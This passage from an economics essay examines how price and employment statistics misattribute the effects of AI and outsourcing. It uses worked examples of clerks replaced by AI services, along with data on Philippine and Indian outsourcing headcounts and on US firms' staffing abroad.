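The error also affects research on jobs. Some economists estimate how much of the fall in factory employment is due to demand, trade and productivity. Houseman points out that if the data understate imports and overstate productivity, these studies will attribute too much of the fall to productivity and too little to offshoring. Houseman also notes in *Measuring the effects of offshoring* that researchers have found similar biases in Europe and Japan.

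The problem is harder for office work, because a firm that closes its payroll department and hires a supplier has no earlier purchase price to compare with. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has considered asking buyers what they pay instead of asking sellers what they charge, which would capture a switch between suppliers. Houseman notes that this wouldn't help here, because the earlier cost was part of the firm's wage bill. Statisticians would have to ask the firm how much it had saved.

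### A $50,000 clerk and a $10,000 service

Suppose a firm has costs of $1 million a year, including $50,000 for a clerk who processes 10,000 invoices. It replaces the clerk with an AI service that processes the same invoices for $10,000, and its sales don't change.

| | Before | After, as the statistics record it | After, with invoice processing valued at its old price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's labour | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |
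| Purchased invoice service | $0 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| All other inputs | $950,000 | $950,000 | $950,000 |
| Total inputs | $1,000,000 | $960,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Change in inputs | | −4% | none |

The firm's productivity rises by about 4 per cent in the middle column but not in the last, because there the firm still uses 10,000 invoices' worth of processing and has only found a cheaper source for it.

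If the $10,000 had gone to a supplier in Manila whose clerk spends just as long on the invoices, the last column would describe the result better. Someone would still be doing the work, for less money, and the 4 per cent gain would be an illusion of the kind Houseman describes. With AI, the hours of work are gone. Provided the AI company isn't selling at a loss, the service uses no more than $10,000 of computing, electricity and engineers' time, so the economy gets the same invoices processed with at least $40,000 less in resources. Productivity has risen, but the statistics record the gain at the firm that bought the service instead of the company that made it.

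The analogy therefore holds for the missing price but not for the conclusion about productivity. It also matters where the AI company is. If the AI company and the buyer are both American, the statistics understate the AI company's output and the buyer's purchases by the same amount, and the two errors cancel out in national output. If the AI company is foreign, the errors don't cancel, and the United States seems to produce more than it does, as with offshoring.

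The formula applies more directly when a firm already buys the work from outside. If 30 per cent of bookkeeping bureaus' business moves to AI services that cost 80 per cent less, the true price of bookkeeping falls by 24 per cent while the index stays flat. If customers have to spend half the saving on checking the AI's entries, the discount shrinks to 40 per cent and the true price falls by 12 per cent.

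An economist who sees only the firm's accounts can't tell the two cases apart. In both, the firm has one fewer clerk, $10,000 more in purchased services and the same sales.

SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output*, an article in an industry newsletter that sells its own data on the subject, makes a stronger claim that is wrong for services one business buys from another. In its example, a firm replaces a $10,000 personnel service from an outside provider with $10 of AI, and the article concludes that gross domestic product (GDP) falls by $9,990. But GDP counts only final products, so the provider's lost income reappears as higher profit at the firm that no longer pays it, unless that firm cuts its own prices. The argument works better for households, which are final buyers. When a family writes a will with AI instead of paying a lawyer, the fee does disappear from GDP.

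The article's argument is better supported for work that moves between industries. If a hospital uses AI to process its paperwork, the spending counts as sales by a software company, and the hospital's own output may look stagnant.

### Contractors and agencies at home

Firms can find cheaper clerks at home as well as abroad. Houseman cites an estimate by Yuskavage, Strassner and Medeiros that American companies selling services other firms could perform themselves grew from 7 per cent of GDP in 1982 to 12 per cent in 2006.

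Contracting out office work moves jobs between industries in the statistics even when the people, desks and duties stay the same. For example, an insurer with 100 claims clerks might transfer 40 of them to a temporary agency, which supplies them back to the insurer. The next year, the insurer might buy AI software and ask the agency for 30 fewer clerks.

| | Start | After the transfer | After the software |
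|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks counted in insurance | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Clerks counted in business services | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Clerks in total | 100 | 100 | 70 |

Employment figures by industry would show insurance losing 40 per cent of its clerks in a year when nobody lost a job. The next year, when AI displaces 30 people, the figures would show steady employment in insurance and a loss at temporary agencies, where warehouse workers and cleaners are also counted. The insurer could also truthfully tell the Census Bureau that AI hadn't changed its number of employees.

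If an insurer replaced 40 of its clerks with clerks from a staffing agency, a count by occupation would show the correct total as long as the agency reported their occupation accurately. But if the insurer replaced the 40 with self-employed bookkeepers, the government's employer survey would record a loss of 40 jobs, because it leaves out the self-employed.

Contracting out also distorts measured productivity. Houseman explains that if a manufacturer cuts its own clerks' wages, its measured productivity doesn't change, because it still uses the same hours of labour. But its productivity appears to rise if it gets the same wage cut by hiring the clerks through a contractor. An economist looking for AI's effects in productivity figures would need to rule this out.

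### Jobs lost in the Philippines or India

Much of the work that AI does best had moved abroad before AI could do it. In the study of 5,172 customer service agents, for example, most worked outside the United States. If an American company halves the work it buys from a call centre in Cebu, American employment doesn't change.

Employment in the Philippine outsourcing industry is still growing. It rose from 1.82 million in 2024 to 1.9 million in 2025, and the industry expects nearly 1.97 million in 2026 (Manila Bulletin, 2026). Contact centres and related services account for 1.68 million workers, after adding about 60,000 (Quiambao, 2026).

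In July 2026, the Philippine IT-BPM industry's association, IBPAP (2026), forecast that the industry would have between 1.85 and 2.14 million workers by 2028, below the 2.5 million targeted in its 2022 plan. The lower figure would mean fewer workers than in 2025. BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026) attributed the change to AI and tougher competition from other countries.

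| | Workers | Revenue | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.90 million | $40 billion | $21,100 |
| 2026, forecast | 1.97 million | $42 billion | $21,300 |
| 2028, original target | 2.5 million | $59 billion | $23,600 |
| 2028, new best case | 2.14 million | $50.5 billion | $23,600 |
| 2028, new worst case | 1.85 million | $43.3 billion | $23,400 |

Revenue per worker is almost the same in the new forecasts as in the old plan. The association has cut its job forecast because it expects less business, not because it expects each worker to bring in more money than planned. AI could still be a cause, since foreign clients may be sending less work because their own software now does it. AI may also lower the price of a call as fast as it raises the number each worker handles, which would leave revenue per worker unchanged.

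Ammachchi (2026) argues in the trade press article *The Philippine Paradox* that revenue is pulling away from employment. The evidence is mixed. Revenue grew 1.0 percentage point faster than employment in 2023 but only 0.6 points faster in 2025, and the 1.7-point gap for 2026 is a forecast. Employment growth has clearly slowed, from 8.2 per cent in 2023 to 4.4 per cent in 2025. At the 2023 rate, the industry would have had about 70,000 more workers in 2025, but an industry rarely keeps growing by 8 per cent a year, with or without AI.

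The original target may have been too high. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the Philippine economist JC Punongbayan calculates that reaching the target of 2.5 million would have taken growth of 9.6 per cent a year. Punongbayan also mentions a cause unrelated to automation. American politicians have proposed measures, including a bipartisan bill, to keep call centres in the United States, and clients may postpone expansion in the Philippines until they see what passes.

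Philippine headcounts also leave out some losses, because employers may put workers on "floating status" for up to six months, which suspends their work without ending their employment. According to Ammachchi, the American contractor TTEC allegedly did this to at least 1,500 call-centre workers, and former employees say they lost their jobs after the telephone company Verizon ended its contract. Unions say thousands of workers are on floating status. Philippine companies rarely announce layoffs, so an outsider would have trouble telling whether a client had automated the work, moved it to another country or just lost customers. However, Concentrix, a large call-centre company, has announced a new site with 4,000 jobs.

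Figures from India conflict, and they are less informative about clerks because the country's largest outsourcing companies mainly sell software and computer services. The five biggest added 16,055 employees in the six months to September 2026 (Business Standard, *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak*, 2026). One of them, Tata Consultancy Services, had 598,056 staff at the end of that period (Dhruvaraj, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*, 2026). But the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) cites data from the staffing firm Xpheno showing a 3 per cent fall in headcount at major companies in 2026. Xpheno's figures are for IT and engineering staff, which may explain the difference. The companies' own totals are probably the better guide to whether they are shrinking.

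### Firms that do both

A firm may also use AI at home while hiring more people abroad. Broecke's review cites a 2020 study by Stapleton, which found that firms using machine learning bought more services from abroad, especially from developing countries such as India. Nordås and Tang found that industries more exposed to AI tended to offshore less of their core business and their transport and logistics, but more of their IT, management and research. Both studies show that AI and offshoring can grow together, but they predate AI that can hold a conversation or read a messy invoice, so they don't show that this still happens in customer service.

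The more recent American data sources each cover only half of the question. Revelio Labs' *American Companies Are Offshoring High-Paying, Remote-Friendly Jobs* (2025) used online professional profiles to follow companies headquartered in the United States. Between 2019 and 2024 their staff abroad grew by 32 per cent and their American staff by 16.7 per cent. In jobs that suit remote work, staff abroad grew by 49 per cent and American staff by 34 per cent, while in other jobs the two grew at the same rate. Where pay abroad was 10 per cent lower than at home, employment abroad grew about 13 percentage points faster. The ten roles that grew fastest abroad included economists, software engineers and recruiters, but no clerical roles. The shift abroad slowed after mid-2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared, so generative AI can't have started the slowdown.

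Revelio Labs has no data on these companies' use of AI, and *Organizational Technology Ladders* has none on offshoring. The paper found that firms with more remote vacancies also advertised more for generative AI skills in the year to September 2024, though remote hiring explained only 11 per cent of the variation between firms. Occupations that switched to remote work fastest between 2019 and 2022 also had the largest increases in demand for AI skills afterwards.

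When a firm has clerks at home and abroad, its choice of where to cut can make job losses from AI look like offshoring. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims clerks in Ohio and 100 at a supplier in Manila, and AI removes the need for 80 of the 200. If the insurer cuts its order in Manila, it still has 100 clerks in Ohio, and US services imports fall. If it cuts in Ohio, where each clerk costs more, 20 clerks remain there and 100 in Manila. The share of its clerks abroad rises from 50 to 83 per cent, although no work has moved. An economist with the insurer's staff list but no record of its software would probably conclude that it had sent the jobs overseas.
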